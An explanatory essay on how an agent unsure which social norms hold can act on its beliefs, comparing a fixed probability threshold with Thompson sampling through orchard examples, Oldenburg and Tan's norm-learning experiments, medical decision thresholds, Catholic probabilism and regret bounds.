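# Thresholds versus Thompson sampling when an agent is unsure which norms hold

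## The decision that remains after an agent has formed beliefs about norms

Social norms are rules, often unwritten, that the members of a group generally follow. A newcomer has to work them out from behaviour and then decide how far to act on a conclusion that may be wrong. Suppose a hungry newcomer arrives at a settlement beside an apple orchard and, over a morning, sees several people walk up to the orchard's edge, turn and go round it. There may be a rule against going in, but the apples may also be sour, or the people may have already eaten or simply been heading somewhere else. The newcomer has to choose whether to go in before knowing which explanation is right, and estimating how likely the rule is doesn't settle that choice. If the estimate is 30%, going in risks breaking a real rule, while staying out probably means missing a meal for nothing.

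A *norm* is a rule that sorts behaviour into compliance and violation, and it *holds* when the population generally complies with it. A *prohibition* is a norm that forbids an effect at all times ("never take apples from someone else's orchard"). An *obligation* is a norm that applies only once something triggers it, and then requires the agent to reach a goal within a set time ("when the river gets dirty, clean it within twenty steps"). Several norms can hold together, so the newcomer is uncertain about which *norm set*, or combination of candidate norms, is in force. The *posterior* is the set of probabilities the newcomer assigns to the candidates after its observations.

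People seem to reason in roughly this way. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019) describes an experiment in which 200 Americans read two short stories, one about returning a tray in a restaurant and one about dropping litter, and judged how likely it was that a norm existed. Their estimates fell when a character broke the supposed norm and rose again when an onlooker objected. A model that used both norms and private desires to explain behaviour matched these judgements better than models that used only one of the two. The distinction matters for the orchard. A desire belongs to one person, whereas a norm bears on everybody, so observations of different people can add up to evidence for a norm. (Many participants were sure of the norms before anyone in the story had acted, so the experiment was better at detecting how people lower an estimate than how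 they raise one.)

Telling a rule from a habit is harder, and language models do it badly. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, put a newcomer model into a small community of agents that shared their reasoning only with those who followed a hidden norm about how to write. When the community also had habits that nobody enforced, the newcomer copied them along with the norm, even when it was explicitly penalized for needless imitation. In one description of the norm that it learned, every response had to include four different markers, although the community enforced only one of them.

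### A game with norms in it

Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, formalize the newcomer's problem by adding norms to a Markov game. In a Markov game, several agents act repeatedly in a shared environment, and the next state depends only on the current state and everyone's actions. Each agent receives its own reward, which represents what it wants for itself. They call the version with norms a norm-augmented Markov game.

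A norm in this game is a function that maps an agent's history of states and actions to 0 for compliance or 1 for violation. Before observing anything, each agent assigns every candidate norm a prior, which is its probability that the whole population will comply with the norm at least a fraction 1 − ε of the time. Here ε is a tolerated rate of violation, so a norm can hold even if someone occasionally breaks it. The prior for a set of norms is the product of the priors of its members.

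The environment adapts games from Melting Pot, a suite that DeepMind (2021) built to rank learning algorithms by how well they generalise to new social situations. Agents gain 1 for each apple they eat and lose 0.01 for each action. Apples grow back faster when more apples surround them and more slowly as the nearby river gets dirtier, so someone has to clean it. Coloured regions mark each agent's territory but have no physical effect, and an agent's appearance shows whether it is a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian". One prohibition forbids moving onto a cell that holds apples in foreign territory. One obligation requires a cleaner to clean the river within 20 steps of finding it more than 30% dirty. Oldenburg and Tan combined conditions and numerical cut-offs like these to generate 68 candidate norms (31 prohibitions and 37 obligations), including some with no obvious use, such as a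 ban on moving while facing north.

An agent that is certain which norms hold can plan around them. While foraging, it weighs the reward of each move against the penalty for breaking a prohibition. When an obligation comes into force, it stops foraging and plans a route to the required goal, still avoiding prohibited moves where it can. Planning this way requires a definite list of norms, which the newcomer does not have.

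### Learning from what others do

The newcomer can improve its estimates of which norms hold by observing the other agents. For each candidate norm, it predicts how they would act if that norm held, compares the prediction with what they did, and updates by Bayes' rule, so the norm's new probability is proportional to its old probability times the probability of the observed action under the norm. To make these predictions, it runs the same planner for the other agents that it uses for itself. The planner gives every action a value, which is the reward to expect from taking it and planning sensibly afterwards. The newcomer assumes that an agent picks an action with probability proportional to the exponential of that value, so better actions are more likely but none is certain.

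A stripped-down case shows the arithmetic. Another agent can step into the orchard and eat an apple, or step elsewhere; later steps do not count. The other settings come from Oldenburg and Tan: a prior of 0.05 for the prohibition and a violation cost of 1. If there is no such norm, going in is worth 0.99 and stepping elsewhere −0.01, and the newcomer expects the agent to stay out about 27% of the time. If the norm holds, the violation cost cancels the apple, the two moves have equal value, and the newcomer expects the agent to stay out 50% of the time. Then the agent stays out:

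$$p = \frac{0.5 \times 0.05}{0.5 \times 0.05 + 0.27 \times 0.95} \approx 0.09$$

One observation has raised the probability from 5% to 9%. Ten such observations in a row would raise it to about 96%. If the first agent had gone in instead, the probability would have dropped to about 3.5%.

These numbers depend heavily on how much the newcomer thinks the others mind breaking the rule. If it assumes that a violation lowers their utility by 10, an agent that knows the norm will almost never go in. One avoidance then raises the probability to 16% and five raise it to 97%, but a single entry after that lowers it below 1%. The calculation also assumes that everybody wants apples. A newcomer that thought the apples might be sour should treat each avoidance as weaker evidence.

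The newcomer also treats all the other agents as if they knew the norms with certainty, which is a strong assumption. Oldenburg and Tan concede that the others might be guessing too, but they accept the assumption because it lets each agent infer the norms directly, without having to infer what everyone else believes about them. As a result, the newcomer gives the same weight to a bystander who keeps out of the orchard on a hunch as to one who grew up with the rule.

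Current language models learn much less from watching others than this idealised learner does. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models 200 steps in a simulated community with a hidden and deliberately arbitrary norm, then tested them in new episodes with their final belief about the norm fixed. The best model, Claude Opus 5, finished its task without a violation in 55.3% of episodes on the layout where it had learned. GPT-5.6 Sol managed 44.0%, and 90.7% when the researchers told it the norm, so its main difficulty was learning the norm rather than obeying it. Models corrected their beliefs mainly after their own violations, and hardly at all after seeing others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol kept believing that moving near members of another group was banned while other agents made 173 such moves without penalty. Oldenburg and Tan's agents have to learn from observation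 alone, because nobody in their experiments punishes anyone.

### Too many norm sets

Suppose the learning has gone well and the newcomer has a posterior. In principle it already knows what to maximise. Oldenburg and Tan define a norm-augmented reward, which is the agent's ordinary reward minus the violation cost it should expect under the posterior:

$$R' = R - \sum_{N} P(N \mid h) \sum_{\nu \in N} C(\nu)\,\nu(h)$$

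Here *h* is the history so far, including the move in question, *N* runs over all norm sets, and *ν* runs over the norms in each set. *C*(*ν*) is the cost of violating *ν*, and *ν*(*h*) is 1 if the history violates *ν* and 0 if not. For each norm set, the agent adds up the costs of the violations it would commit and weights the total by the set's probability.

There are too many norm sets to go through one by one. Each of the 68 candidate norms is either in a set or out of it, which makes 2⁶⁸ sets, roughly 3 × 10²⁰. A computer that went through a billion of them every second would need more than 9,000 years for one pass, and the posterior changes with every step of the game. Because the penalties for violating norms are added together, an agent that knew the separate probability of each norm could calculate the expected reward with one term per norm instead of a sum over norm sets. But to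 get those probabilities exactly, it would in general have to go through the norm sets anyway.

Oldenburg and Tan therefore use a *mean-field approximation*, which treats the candidate norms as independent. Each norm keeps its own probability, and the agent updates it as though that norm were the only one that might hold. This lets the agent make 68 small updates instead of one joint update that would be infeasible to compute.

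The mean-field update loses the link between norms that explain the same behaviour. For example, suppose two candidate norms, "keep out of other people's orchards" and "keep off any cell with apples", each have a prior of 0.05. The newcomer watches five people decline to enter a stranger's orchard full of apples, and assumes as before that a violation would carry a penalty of 10 for them. The mean-field update raises the probability of both norms to 97%. An exact calculation gives each about 51%, because either norm alone accounts for everything the newcomer saw, and the chance that both hold is only about 3%. The newcomer should be nearly sure that it must keep out of this orchard, but quite unsure which norm requires this. Statisticians call the missing step explaining away, and Oldenburg and Tan suggest its absence as a likely reason their agents learned overlapping norms.

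### Two rules for acting on the beliefs

The newcomer now has a probability for each norm, but its planner accepts only a definite set of norms. Oldenburg and Tan offer two simple ways to choose that set from the probabilities.

*Thresholding* means complying with a norm exactly when its probability is at least a threshold, written θ. They set θ to 0.95.

*Thompson sampling* means drawing one norm set at random from the posterior and acting as if it were the true one. The agent follows that set for *K* steps, the resampling period, and then draws again. Oldenburg and Tan use a *K* of 10 or 15 in their experiments. They also call the method probability matching, which means choosing each option with a frequency equal to its probability of being right. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) traces the method to a 1933 proposal for allocating experimental effort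 in clinical trials. Under the mean-field approximation, the agent includes each candidate norm independently, with its own probability, so a norm with probability 0.3 is included in three draws out of ten on average.

Thresholding and Thompson sampling lead to different behavior even before the newcomer has observed anything. If each of 68 candidate norms has a probability of 0.05, a newcomer using thresholding obeys none of them. One using Thompson sampling obeys between three and four on average, and the set changes from draw to draw. Only about 3% of draws contain no norms.

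Oldenburg and Tan claim that thresholding has low variance and may be appropriate when violations have serious enough consequences. They also claim that sampling can promote exploration, especially when the agent is very uncertain about which norms hold. They give each claim a single sentence and did not compare the two rules on the same task.

A smaller example makes the claims easier to check. There is one candidate norm, the prohibition on entering the orchard, and it holds with probability *p*. Breaking it when it holds costs *C* = 10, the *violation cost*. Obeying it costs *b* = 1, the *compliance cost*, which is the apple the newcomer goes without whether or not the rule is real. On each occasion the losses are these:

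| | The norm holds (probability *p*) | The norm does not hold (probability 1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 1 | 1 |
| Go in | 10 | 0 |

The penalty of 10 used here is higher than in the setting of Oldenburg and Tan, where a violation carries a penalty of 1. With a penalty of 1, a single violation loses no more than the apple is worth, so even a newcomer certain of the rule would have no reason in this table to stay out.

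Suppose *p* is 0.3, θ is 0.95, and no new evidence arrives. The newcomer enters the orchard every period under thresholding, but only about seven periods in ten under sampling.

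## The case for a threshold

Under thresholding, a newcomer's behaviour changes only when new evidence moves a norm's probability across θ, so other people can plan around it, even if the newcomer is making a mistake by entering the orchard every period. Anyone who knows the newcomer's beliefs and threshold can work out which norms it will obey. The newcomer can also explain its choice afterwards ("I stayed out because I thought the ban was 96% likely, and I obey anything above 95%"), and a critic can dispute either number.

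The rule takes very little computation. With the 68 candidate norms of Oldenburg and Tan, the agent makes 68 comparisons and gives its planner one list. As long as no probability crosses the threshold, the list stays the same and the agent can keep using its existing plans.

This stability matters most for obligations, because they take time to carry out. If a cleaner needs 15 steps to reach the river and clean it, and uses Thompson sampling with a new draw every 10 steps, it will draw again at least once before it finishes. If it gives the cleaning obligation a probability of 0.7, each new draw has a 30% chance of leaving the obligation out, and then the cleaner goes back to the apples with the river still dirty. Oldenburg and Tan suspect that something like this contributed to their finding that a population that redrew its norms every 10 steps forgot all its obligations. A cleaner that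 uses a threshold gives up the job only if new evidence pushes the obligation's probability below θ.

The agent can still switch often if the probability hovers around θ. An agent whose belief drifts between 0.94 and 0.96 will adopt and abandon the norm with every other observation. A second, lower threshold for abandoning a norm would prevent most of this switching, but it would be one more number to choose.

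### Where to set the threshold

For one norm and one decision, the costs determine the best threshold. Staying out of the orchard costs *b* for certain and going in costs *pC* on average, so the newcomer should comply when

$$pC \ge b, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p \ge \theta = \frac{b}{C}$$

With an apple worth 1 and a penalty of 10 for a violation, the threshold is 0.1. At *p* = 0.3, the newcomer loses 3 on average by going in and 1 by staying out, so with a threshold of 0.95 it loses three times as much as it needs to. It would keep going in even at *p* = 0.94, when the expected penalty is 9.4 per apple.

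Costly violations therefore require a low threshold. If breaking the rule costs 100, the newcomer should stay out whenever the ban is at least 1% likely. Oldenburg and Tan suggest thresholding when violations are costly, which is good advice only if the threshold falls as the cost rises. An agent with θ fixed at 0.95 waits for near-certainty before complying, so it loses more when violations cost more. A threshold of 0.95 is exactly right only when *b* = 0.95*C*, for example when an apple is worth 1 and a violation costs about 1.05.

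Their own settings come close to this for an apple that the agent cannot replace, because the apple and the violation are both worth 1. But there are usually other apples. Suppose that a forbidden apple is one step away and a permitted one is three steps away. The agents in the game value a reward 10% less for every step they wait, and they lose 0.01 for each step they take. Counting only this meal, the forbidden apple is worth 0.99 and the permitted one about 0.78. An agent that obeys the ban gives up 0.21, so the best threshold is 0.21.

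What an agent gives up by complying varies between norms and from moment to moment, so no single θ can suit all 68 candidates. A probability of 0.95 makes more sense as a standard for announcing that a norm exists than for deciding whether to risk breaking it.

### The same calculation in medicine

Doctors have to decide whether to treat patients who may not have the disease. Let *B* be the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, and *H* the net harm of treating one who does not. The doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above *H*/(*B* + *H*), which doctors call the treatment threshold. In the orchard, obeying corresponds to treating, and the norm holding corresponds to the patient being ill. Obeying a norm that doesn't exist does harm *b*, so *H* = *b*. Obeying one that does exist avoids the penalty but still gives up the apple, so *B* = *C* − *b*. The treatment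 threshold is therefore *b*/*C*.

A doctor can often order a test before deciding whether to treat. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, derived two thresholds for the probability of disease in this situation. Below the lower one the doctor withholds treatment, above the higher one the doctor treats without testing, and in between the doctor tests and acts on the result. The thresholds depend on the test's reliability and risks and on the treatment's benefits and risks. A test is useful only if its result could move the probability across the treatment threshold. The National Academies give the example of an exercise test that many physicians would not order for diagnosis, because the probability of disease would be 0.98 after an abnormal result and still 0.76 after a normal one.

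The newcomer could do the same. Suppose it can find a resident who will say truthfully whether the ban exists, and asking means a loss of 0.2. The expected loss from asking is then 0.2 plus the apple it gives up if the answer is yes, or 0.2 + *p* in total. This is smaller than the expected loss from going in once *p* exceeds about 0.02, and smaller than the loss from staying out until *p* reaches 0.8. So the newcomer should go in below 2%, stay out above 80%, and ask in between. The threshold of 0.1 now applies only when there's nobody to ask. Plain thresholding has no such middle range, because the agent acts on its current beliefs and learns only from what it happens to see.

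### Catholic theologians and doubtful laws

From the late sixteenth century, long before anyone wrote such thresholds as formulas, Catholic casuists (theologians who applied moral principles to particular cases) disagreed about what a person may do when it is doubtful whether a law forbids an action. They called the opinion that the law forbids it "safe" and the opinion that the person is free to act "less safe". Catholic Answers' *Probabilism* (2019) describes five systems, which differ in how much support the less safe opinion needs before a person may act on it. The last column of the table translates them roughly into the terms used for the orchard, where *p* is the probability that the law exists.

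| System | A person may act on the less safe opinion if it is | The person obeys when *p* is |
|---|---|---|
| Tutiorism, or rigorism | certain, or very nearly so | anything above almost 0 |
| Probabiliorism | more probable than the safe opinion | 0.5 or more |
| Equiprobabilism | about as probable as the safe opinion | clearly above 0.5 |
| Probabilism | solidly probable, even if the safe opinion is more so | so high that the other opinion lacks solid support |
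| Laxism | slightly probable | close to 1 |

The entry for equiprobabilism covers doubts about whether a law exists. If the law had certainly existed and the doubt was whether it had lapsed, equiprobabilists required the less safe opinion to be more probable than the safer one.

On this scale, Oldenburg and Tan's 0.95 falls somewhere between probabilism and laxism, while the orchard's 0.1 is on the strict side, between tutiorism and probabiliorism. Pope Innocent XI condemned laxism in 1679, and in 1690 Pope Alexander VIII condemned the opposite extreme, the claim that a person may not follow even the most probable opinion in favour of liberty.

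The translation is rough because the casuists called an opinion "probable" if it had enough support to win the assent of many prudent people. Most probabilists accepted an opinion if five or six learned and prudent theologians had reached it independently. Two opposed opinions could both be probable in this sense, whereas the probability that a law exists and the probability that it doesn't must add up to one.

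The probabilists' main argument was that a doubtful law does not bind, because a legislator has to make a law known before it can oblige anyone. They also argued that ordinary people can't tell which of two well-supported opinions has slightly more support, so a rule that requires the comparison is useless to them. This is a version of the argument that a threshold takes little computation. Equiprobabilists answered that experts had often made the comparison already, and that everyone else could rely on their conclusions.

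In *The Provincial Letters*, Pascal attacked probabilism by having a Jesuit explain it. In the letter dated 20 March 1656, the Jesuit cites a ruling that a person may deliberately seek an occasion of sin for their own or a neighbour's spiritual or temporal advantage. One celebrated casuist had said so, and another had quoted him with approval. Critics argued more generally that probabilism easily led to laxism, because people tend to find flimsy arguments convincing when they like the conclusion, and five or six serious authors can be found to support almost anything. According to Catholic Answers, probabilists replied that these authors count only if they are notable for learning and prudence, reached their view independently, and have left no opposing argument unanswered.

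The reply tightens the standard of evidence without changing the threshold. The standard of evidence seems to me the right place to look for a general weakness of high thresholds, since they leave more room for self-serving estimates.

If a newcomer wants the apples and its honest estimate is 0.96, it has to lower that estimate by only two points to get below a threshold of 0.95. It would have to disregard nearly everything it had seen to get below a threshold of 0.1.

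A later and less popular system, compensationism, comes closest to the formula *b*/*C*. It requires a stronger reason for acting when the law is more important or more likely to exist, which amounts to requiring that *b* be larger than *pC*. Probabilists objected that if an action brings no particular benefit, this system forbids it on the slightest doubt, and so leads back to tutiorism. The formula has the same consequence, because when *b* is zero the threshold is also zero, and the agent obeys every norm it can't rule out. Probabilists also held that liberty is itself a sufficient reason for acting when a law is uncertain, which in the formula means that *b* is never quite zero.

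US tax law has a comparable scale for taxpayers who are unsure what a rule requires. A position on a tax return may be "more likely than not" correct, have "substantial authority", or have only a "reasonable basis". Treasury regulations define the strictest standard as a likelihood above 50%. They rank substantial authority below it and a reasonable basis lower still, but give neither a percentage, so the figures advisers quote for them are conventions. A taxpayer with substantial authority can generally avoid the penalty for understating tax even if the position later fails. One with only a reasonable basis generally must also disclose the position to avoid the penalty, which makes it easier for the authorities to check.

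### Duties without a price

The formula *b*/*C* requires a number for *C*, and some moral theories don't provide one. On these theories, certain duties, such as the duty not to kill an innocent person, outweigh any ordinary benefit. If *C* is infinite, the threshold is zero, and the slightest chance of a violation rules an action out. But driving a friend to the airport carries a small risk of killing a pedestrian, and hardly anyone thinks it is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes the natural response, which is to permit actions whose risk of violating the duty is below some fixed probability. It also describes the natural objection that choosing any particular number, such as 0.1% rather than 0.2%, looks arbitrary.

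In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney uses stochastic dominance to derive a threshold of 0.5 without measuring how bad each mistake would be. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every level of value, it is at least as likely to reach that level or better, and for some level it is more likely. Suppose you have tickets to a game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. Tarsney ranks the outcomes, from best to worst, as keeping a real promise, going to the game when there was no promise, painting when there was no promise, and breaking a real promise. If the promise is 50% likely, painting is at least as likely as the game to reach every level, and more likely to reach some. At 49%, the game has a 51% chance of reaching the second-best level or better and painting has only 49%, so painting no longer dominates.

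This works only because keeping a promise counts as the best outcome. In the orchard, the newcomer gains nothing by obeying a real ban, and loses nothing only by going in when there is no ban. Staying out therefore never dominates going in unless the ban is certain. Tarsney also concedes that a threshold of 0.5 looks much too permissive for grave duties, since a judge should not feel free to punish someone who is 49% likely to be innocent. Tarsney presents 0.5 as a minimum that leaves room for stricter principles.

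Another approach treats breaking the duty as a large but finite harm and caps the good that can be weighed against it. In the encyclopedia's example, saving lives can be worth at most 100, however many lives there are, and killing an innocent person counts as a harm of 1,000. Killing for certain is then never justified, but a risk of killing of up to 10% can be. The ratio and the threshold are the same as in the orchard. The threshold is no longer arbitrary, but only because breaking the duty now counts as a finite harm.

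### Several norms at once

Thresholds have a different problem when an agent takes several risks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with two skiers, each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. You can stop each skier only by shooting, which you may do if the skier is a murderer but not if the skier is unaware of the danger. The chance that a given skier is innocent is just below your threshold, so you may shoot either one, but the chance that at least one of them is innocent is above it, so apparently you may not shoot both.

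This is less of a paradox than it looks when the penalties for breaking norms simply add up. If each violation brings its own apple and its own possible penalty, the newcomer can weigh each apple against its penalty separately, even if it will almost certainly break some real norm in the long run. The problem arises when a single action breaks several candidate norms, because the newcomer then has only one apple to weigh against all the possible penalties.

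Many of the prohibitions in Oldenburg and Tan's list overlap in this way. For example, stepping onto a cell with a lone apple on someone else's land breaks about 20 of the 31 prohibitions, including "don't step on a cell with an apple", "don't step on other people's property", and a long series that forbids taking apples with fewer than one, two, three or more apples around them. Each prohibition starts with a probability of 0.05 of being a real norm. With a violation cost of 10 and a threshold of 0.1, the newcomer ignores all of them and takes the apple. Yet on average it breaks about one real norm, so its expected violation cost is about 10, for an apple worth 1.

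The agent can also make the opposite mistake. Four candidate norms forbid moving while facing north, east, south and west respectively. Obeying any one of them hardly hinders the agent, because it can turn and face another way, so the formula assigns each a very low threshold. An agent that obeyed all four would never move again. No choice of θ fixes both mistakes, because the burden on the agent depends on its whole course of action, while the formula evaluates each norm separately.

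### A learner that used a threshold

Oldenburg and Tan tested thresholding in an experiment on learning by observation. Three experienced agents (a cleaner, a farmer and an egalitarian) were certain of up to five norms and followed them. A fourth agent, also an egalitarian, watched the others for 300 steps and complied with any of the 68 candidate norms whose probability reached 0.95. The researchers ran each condition 13 times.

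They measured precision, the share of the norms above the threshold that the experienced agents really practised, and recall, the share of the practised norms that got above the threshold. With all five norms in force, the averages were:

| Steps observed | 75 | 150 | 225 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Recall | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.83 |

The learner found most of the real norms within 300 steps, which Oldenburg and Tan contrast with the millions of steps that learners without a model of the environment need. But it picked up false norms even faster. Dividing the averages suggests that about 13 norms had passed the threshold by the end, roughly four real and nine false. When the experienced agents practised only one norm, final precision was 0.06, which again implies about nine false norms. The number of false norms seems to have depended little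 on how many real ones there were.

Oldenburg and Tan looked through the individual runs and give two explanations. One is that the learner mistook facts about the environment for rules. For instance, somebody kept cleaning the river, so the others never experienced it more than 55% dirty, and the learner concluded that nobody may move when it is that dirty. The other is that the candidate norms overlap, which the mean-field approximation cannot account for. They suggest that a better learner might first estimate each norm separately and then combine the estimates into probabilities for whole norm sets.

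The learner also missed a real norm, the farmer's obligation to pay the cleaner in apples. After 300 steps, its belief in this obligation averaged only 0.4. The farmer had to run after the cleaner to pay, and often failed to do so in time, so the learner tended to conclude that there was no obligation. A farmer with the same belief and a threshold of 0.95 would never pay. By the formula, it should pay whenever a violation costs at least two and a half times as much as the payment.

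These results are stronger evidence against the learner's probabilities than against the threshold. If the probabilities had been well calibrated, at least 95% of the norms above 0.95 would have been real, but only 32% were. Raising the threshold might not help, since a learner this overconfident may be just as wrong at 0.99. It makes more sense to treat a norm above 0.95 as having about a one-in-three chance of being real, and to apply the formula to that probability. Obeying such a norm is then worthwhile if a violation costs a little over three times as much as compliance. With the orchard's costs, and setting aside the overlaps, the newcomer should obey all 13 norms, even though nine of them don't exist.

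The false norms do damage only in some situations. The ban on moving near a very dirty river does the learner no harm while the cleaner does its job. If the cleaner left, the river would pass 55%, and the ban would keep the learner still when somebody needed to clean it.

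## The case for sampling a norm set and following it for a period

With a threshold of 0.95, a newcomer ignores both a norm that is 90% likely to hold and one that is 1% likely. Under Thompson sampling, it obeys the first in 90% of draws and the second in 1%.

Thompson sampling comes from a 1933 paper in which William Thompson considered how to choose between two medical treatments with unknown success rates. A doctor who always gives the treatment with the better record may settle on the worse one after a few unlucky results, but splitting patients evenly means half of them keep getting the worse treatment long after the records show which one it is. Thompson proposed giving each treatment with the probability that it is the better one. According to Russo and colleagues, academics largely ignored the idea for decades, although several rediscovered it, until two influential articles showed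 how well it worked in practice.

### From two treatments to 68 norms

For the two treatments, the procedure is:

1. Keep a probability distribution over each treatment's recovery rate. At the start, every rate is equally likely.
2. Draw one rate at random from each distribution.
3. Give the next patient the treatment with the higher drawn rate.
4. Update that treatment's distribution with the result, and return to step 2.

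Suppose six of ten patients have recovered on treatment A, and the only patient on treatment B has not. The average of the distribution is 58% for A and 33% for B. A doctor who goes by the averages will stay with A unless A's record gets much worse, even though a treatment that cures 80% of patients fails its first patient a fifth of the time. With Thompson sampling, B has the higher drawn rate in 19% of draws, so the doctor tries it again fairly soon. If B later has two recoveries in ten patients and A's record has not changed, that share drops to 4%.

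In 2000 Malcolm Strens extended the method to agents that make a series of decisions, each of which changes their situation. Such an agent samples a complete model of its environment, works out the best plan for that model, and follows the plan for a while before sampling again. In *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (2013), Osband, Van Roy and Russo gave the method its present name in reinforcement learning and proved a limit on how much an agent using it should expect to lose.

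A norm learner draws a norm set instead of a model of the environment:

1. Go through the 68 candidate norms and include each one with its current probability.
2. Give the resulting set to the planner, and act for *K* steps as if exactly these norms held.
3. During those steps, update the probability of every candidate from what other agents do.
4. Draw a new set.

### Why the exploration fades

Russo and colleagues give an example with three options. The first has succeeded in 600 of 1,000 trials, the second in 400 of 1,000, and the third in 2 of 5. The second and third have the same success rate, but Thompson sampling picks the third 18% of the time and the second almost never, because only the third could still turn out to be better than the first. An agent that experimented by picking options at random would try the second as often as the third, and its trials of the second would be wasted.

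If a norm has probability *p* of holding, the probability that two successive draws differ on it is 2*p*(1 − *p*). This is 50% when *p* is 0.5, 18% when it is 0.9 and 2% when it is 0.99. The newcomer therefore experiments most with the norms it is least sure about, and it experiments less as it learns, without needing a schedule for when to stop.

The sampled norm sets take longer to settle when there are many candidate norms. Even if the newcomer is 99% sure whether each of the 68 norms holds, two successive sets are identical only about a quarter of the time, and on average they differ by a little more than one norm.

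The wavering also fades only if evidence arrives. A newcomer who enters the orchard may learn nothing about the ban if nobody reacts, whereas a doctor who tries treatment B learns something about B. As long as the probability the newcomer assigns to the ban stays the same, its draws will keep wavering.

### Drawing norms together

Thresholding is applied to each norm separately, which caused the problem with the lone apple that about 20 candidate prohibitions forbid taking. Under sampling, the newcomer leaves the apple alone whenever its draw contains at least one of these prohibitions. Each starts with a probability of 0.05, so this happens in 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, of draws, which matches the probability that at least one of the prohibitions holds. Sampling also makes the newcomer very unlikely to obey all four bans on movement, one for each direction, at the same time. At the starting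 probabilities, only about six draws in a million contain all four.

Sampling has a larger advantage when the agent can draw from the exact posterior. After five people had avoided the stranger's orchard, the two overlapping norms that could explain this each had a probability of about 51% under the exact posterior. With a threshold of 0.95, the newcomer would obey neither norm and would walk into an orchard that it is 99% sure it must not enter. A set drawn from that posterior contains at least one of the two norms 99% of the time.

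The agents of Oldenburg and Tan can't benefit from this, because they draw each norm separately. If they assigned each of the two norms its correct probability of 51%, they would leave out both in about 24% of draws. In their game, the mean-field approximation hides this problem by raising both probabilities to 97%. The agents therefore nearly always keep out, but they usually obey one norm too many.

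### What the theory guarantees

*Regret* is the total shortfall against an agent that knew the truth from the start. For problems like the choice between treatments, *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012) gives the bound

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{regret}] = O\!\left(\sqrt{nT \ln T}\right)$$

where *n* is the number of options and *T* the number of rounds. Leaving aside the logarithm, which grows slowly, four times as many patients means at most about twice as much regret. The average loss per patient therefore shrinks towards zero.

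The argument for agents that follow plans starts from the fact that, given everything the agent has seen, the model it draws and the true model have the same probability distribution. The best achievable reward is therefore the same in both on average, so the agent's expected regret over a period equals the reward it expected under the drawn model minus the reward it actually gets. If the agent has high regret, its predictions were also badly wrong, and it can use the discrepancy to correct its beliefs.

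Osband and colleagues turned this observation into a bound that holds for any prior. Goo and Hong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, have since improved it. Suppose there are *S* possible states of the environment and *A* actions, and the agent draws a new model every *K* steps, for *E* periods or *T* = *KE* steps in all. Their bound is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{regret}] = \tilde{O}\!\left(\sqrt{SAK^3E}\right) = \tilde{O}\!\left(K\sqrt{SAT}\right)$$

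where the tilde means that logarithmic factors are left out. There is also a further term that hardly grows with the number of periods. The bound of 2013 was larger by a factor of √*S*, which is ten for an environment with 100 states. In environments whose rules may differ from one step of a period to the next, no algorithm can guarantee slower growth for every prior.

This is a strong result for such a simple method, but its assumptions are demanding. The numbers of states and actions must be finite, rewards must lie between 0 and 1, and the environment must reset after each period. The agent must also draw from its exact posterior and find the best plan for whatever it draws. Regret is averaged over the prior, so the agent may still do badly in particular environments. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) points to modified versions that combine sampling with deliberate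 optimism as a way to get worst-case guarantees.

A norm learner like the one in the orchard violates most of these assumptions. Its posterior and planner are approximate, and the river stays dirty when a new period begins. More seriously, it may not notice its mistakes. If it samples a norm set without the ban and takes the apple, the result matches what it expected, because the violation cost is its own aversion to breaking norms it believes in.

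The guarantee is also informative only in the long run. Even an agent that learns nothing loses at most *KE*, because it can lose no more than 1 per step. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is lower than *KE* only when the number of periods exceeds *SAK*. With 100 states, five actions and ten steps per period, that means more than 5,000 periods, or 50,000 steps, whereas the learner in the observation experiment had 300. An agent with 68 yes-or-no questions to answer in an otherwise familiar environment has much less to learn than the bound allows for, so it could do far better, but the theorem doesn't show that it will.

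Russo and colleagues add that an agent should explore less when its stay is short. A gambler with time for only a few plays should stick with the best arm found so far, even if a slightly better one probably exists. The same applies to a traveller who will spend only an afternoon in the settlement.

In simulations, sampling often does much better than its guarantees suggest. Osband and colleagues tested it on RiverSwim, a standard problem with six positions in a row along a river. The agent can collect a small reward at the near end, or swim against the current, often without success, towards a much larger reward at the far end. Over 10,000 steps, divided into periods of 20, posterior sampling had a total regret of about 69, compared with about 1,260 for an algorithm that assumes unfamiliar actions are as good as the evidence allows.

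### Why the agent keeps a draw for a while

Drawing a new norm set at every step would let an agent use new evidence at once, but the agent might then abandon plans partway, and many plans are worthless until they are complete. Russo and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that starts in the middle of a row of positions. A reward lies at one end, with equal probability left or right, and each episode gives the agent just enough steps to walk straight to either end.

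If the agent draws "left" or "right" once and keeps to it, it reaches an end in the first episode and learns where the reward is, even if it chose the wrong end. If it draws again at every step, it wanders back and forth. With ten steps to each end, its chance of walking straight to the reward is 1 in 1,024 in each episode, and every additional step halves that chance. The agent has the same beliefs and follows each draw correctly in both cases, so it fails in the second only because it never follows any draw for long enough.

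The same problem arises with cleaning the river. A cleaner that keeps turning back spends effort on walking without making the water any cleaner, and observers don't learn that there is an obligation to clean.

A long period has the opposite drawback, because the agent keeps following a bad draw. Suppose the newcomer starts with a probability of 0.05 for the orchard ban and draws a set without it. It then sees one person avoid the orchard at each step. With the numbers used earlier, its probability for the ban reaches 54% after five such observations and 96% after ten. If *K* is 10, the newcomer then draws again and will almost certainly stop taking apples. If *K* is 50, it goes on taking them for another 40 steps, while nearly sure that it shouldn't.

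When no evidence arrives, the length of the period does not change the average number of violations, but with long periods the violations come in long runs.

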